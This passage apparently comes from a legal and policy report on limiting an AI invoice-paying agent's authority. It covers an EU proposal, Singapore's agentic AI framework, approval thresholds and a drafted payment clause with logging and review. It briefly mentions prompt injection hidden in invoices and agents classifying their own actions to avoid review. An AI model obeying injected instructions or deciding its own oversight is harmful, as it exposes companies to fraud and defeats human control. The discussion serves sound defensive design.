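Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, propose limits of this kind for EU contract law. A statute would list legal acts that AI agents may not conclude, or may conclude only with stronger safeguards. The list could include disposing of core assets, changing a company's structure, and making commitments above a set value, such as one million euros, depending on the sector. They are particularly worried about prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an invoice.

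The idea has a precedent for human agents. German commercial law denies a company's general agent the authority to sell the whole business or its land.

Below those limits, Hacker and Holweg would make it easier for AI agents to form contracts. A contract would not be invalid merely because no person had reviewed the agent's actions, and its terms would normally bind the company using the agent. The company would choose a standard grade of authority for the agent in advance, shown to people as a "traffic light" colour and to other agents as machine-readable data. These grades tie authorisation to risk, but they describe what an agent may do, which is closer to agency than to autonomy.

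The proposal's example is Air Canada, which a Canadian tribunal held liable after the airline's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares. Under the proposal, the chatbot could have shown that it had authority to sell ordinary tickets but not to grant rebates, and any rebate it promised would have been void.

Under the proposal, a purely internal limit on the invoice agent would not bind a supplier who neither knew nor should have known about it. If the agent accepted a higher price by email, the company would probably have to pay, even if its own rule required approval. The company would have to tell suppliers about the limit, but doing so would also reveal to fraudsters what figure to stay under. A statutory limit of one million euros would need cumulative wording because fraudsters would know that figure too, and it is far too high to protect most small companies.

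The lawyer adds a shorter list for this agent:

*Even with approval, the agent must not pay one supplier more than 20,000 euros in any 30 days, borrow money, agree to new terms or change its own limits.*

An employee can still do all of these things without the agent. Even with the ceiling, a dishonest supplier on the list could take up to 20,000 euros in a month if a reviewer approves everything.

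### Singapore's framework

Singapore's official guidance recommends a similar combination. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", which this report calls agency. In the framework, autonomy depends on both the detail of the agent's instructions and the level of human involvement.

IMDA advises companies to limit both an agent's actions and its autonomy. They should give an agent only the tools and data it needs, and have it follow a set procedure where the task allows. IMDA reasons that the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions affect how bad a mistake would be, while its autonomy affects how likely one is. This is a good argument for a combined rule, since the recipient list and the ceiling limit the damage from a bad payment, and approval makes one less likely.

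The guidance is less consistent on when payments need approval. One passage lists payments among the irreversible actions that may require it, while another suggests requiring it only for payments above a predefined amount. The company's lawyer faced the same choice, and most companies will probably set a threshold because of the volume of payments.

IMDA also prefers fixed technical limits to written instructions. Having the payment system reject payments to unlisted accounts is safer than telling the invoice agent not to make them, because the agent may misread the instruction or a fraudster may trick the agent into ignoring it.

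Two of the companies described in the framework show how this works:

- **Dayos**, a software company, scored its IT requests on the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and may not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.
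- **Terminal 3**, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets the records the agent may use and a ceiling for the total transfer. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those limits.

Dayos's last group is in effect a company's own list of acts it won't delegate. Terminal 3 needs only one human decision a month because it can predict its wage bill, whereas invoices are harder to predict. Neither account gives an error rate, so the two accounts show that companies can run such systems but not how many mistakes the limits prevent.

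Companies can choose whether to follow Singapore's framework, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Hacker and Holweg's list would be law, and suppliers could use it to check in advance which agreements with an agent are not binding.

### What combining the rules costs

The combined rule takes up to about four hours of staff time a day: 90 minutes for large payments, 100 for changes to the list and up to 53 for the cumulative limit. That is more than twice the 100 minutes that selective approval seemed to need, but only about a twentieth of the time for full approval.

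A combined rule also gives people two definitions to dispute. Suppose a supplier sells its unpaid invoices to a finance company, which asks for payment into its own account. The supplier may say that the finance company has taken its place as the approved recipient. If an employee has approved a batch of fifty payments that includes this one, the company using the agent must also decide whether approving the batch counts as approving each payment in it. A ban on paying unapproved recipients would raise only the first question, and a requirement that an employee approve every payment would raise only the second.

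A person or program also has to classify all 10,000 actions every day, which isn't necessary when a person approves every action. If the classifier misses one in a hundred of the 200 actions that need a person's approval, two a day will go unreviewed. Letting the agent classify its own actions would be worse, because it would then decide when to ask for permission.

Software can classify payments by amount and account number, but emails are harder to classify. A message that accepts a price rise may cost more than any single payment, yet it looks much like a message acknowledging an invoice. *Delegation Rights* (2026) recommends separate permission for each task, so an agent allowed to summarise messages is not automatically allowed to send them. The company could let its agent send only a few standard messages to suppliers, which would leave far fewer emails to classify.

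### The final clause

1. *The agent may pay an invoice only into the account listed for the supplier named in the matching order.*
2. *Only an employee may change the list, after confirming the change with the supplier through contact details the company already had.*
3. *A person must approve any payment that would bring the total paid to that supplier, or under that order, since the last approved payment to 1,000 euros or more.*
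4. *Approval counts only if the person had authority to refuse and saw the invoice, the account and the running total. If nobody is available to approve a payment, the agent must not make it.*
5. *Even with approval, the agent must not pay one supplier more than 20,000 euros in any 30 days, borrow money, agree to new terms or change its own limits.*

The clause creates what *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) calls a "delegation envelope". The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at its edge, and, outside it, stops or refers the matter to a person.

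**Records.** For every payment, the company must record the invoice, the account, the running total and the part of the clause that allowed it. For every approval, it must record who gave it, when, and what was on the screen. It must also log changes to the supplier list, the limits, the model and the agent's tools, in a system that neither the agent nor the reviewers can edit.

Reviewers should give their approval in the payment system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that an approval sent by Slack, a workplace chat service, has uncertain legal effect and is weaker evidence. The company can't rely on the EU's AI Act to make its supplier provide these logs. The Act's logging duty covers high-risk systems (*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026)), and an agent that only pays invoices is probably not one.

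**Review.** A new model or tool should send the company back to the four tests, much as it could void an autonomy certificate. The event that reopens the clause itself is a bad quarter:

*The company must review this clause if mistaken or fraudulent payments of less than 1,000 euros exceed 0.1% of the value of all such payments in a quarter. Until the review ends, the limit in paragraph 3 is 500 euros.*

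With 105,000 euros of small payments on each of 63 working days, the review would start at about 6,600 euros of losses, or eight bad payments of 833 euros. To apply this test, the company must total its mistaken payments every quarter, and should separate those a person approved from those the agent made alone. If most of the losses came from approved payments, a lower limit would only send more payments to the same careless reviewers, so the company should replace or retrain them first.

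European payment law uses a similar trigger. Banks may skip identity checks on payments they judge low-risk, but they lose this exemption after two consecutive quarters of excessive fraud and regain it after one acceptable quarter. In the company's version, the lower limit could double the number of extra reviews, which gives managers a reason to finish the review quickly.
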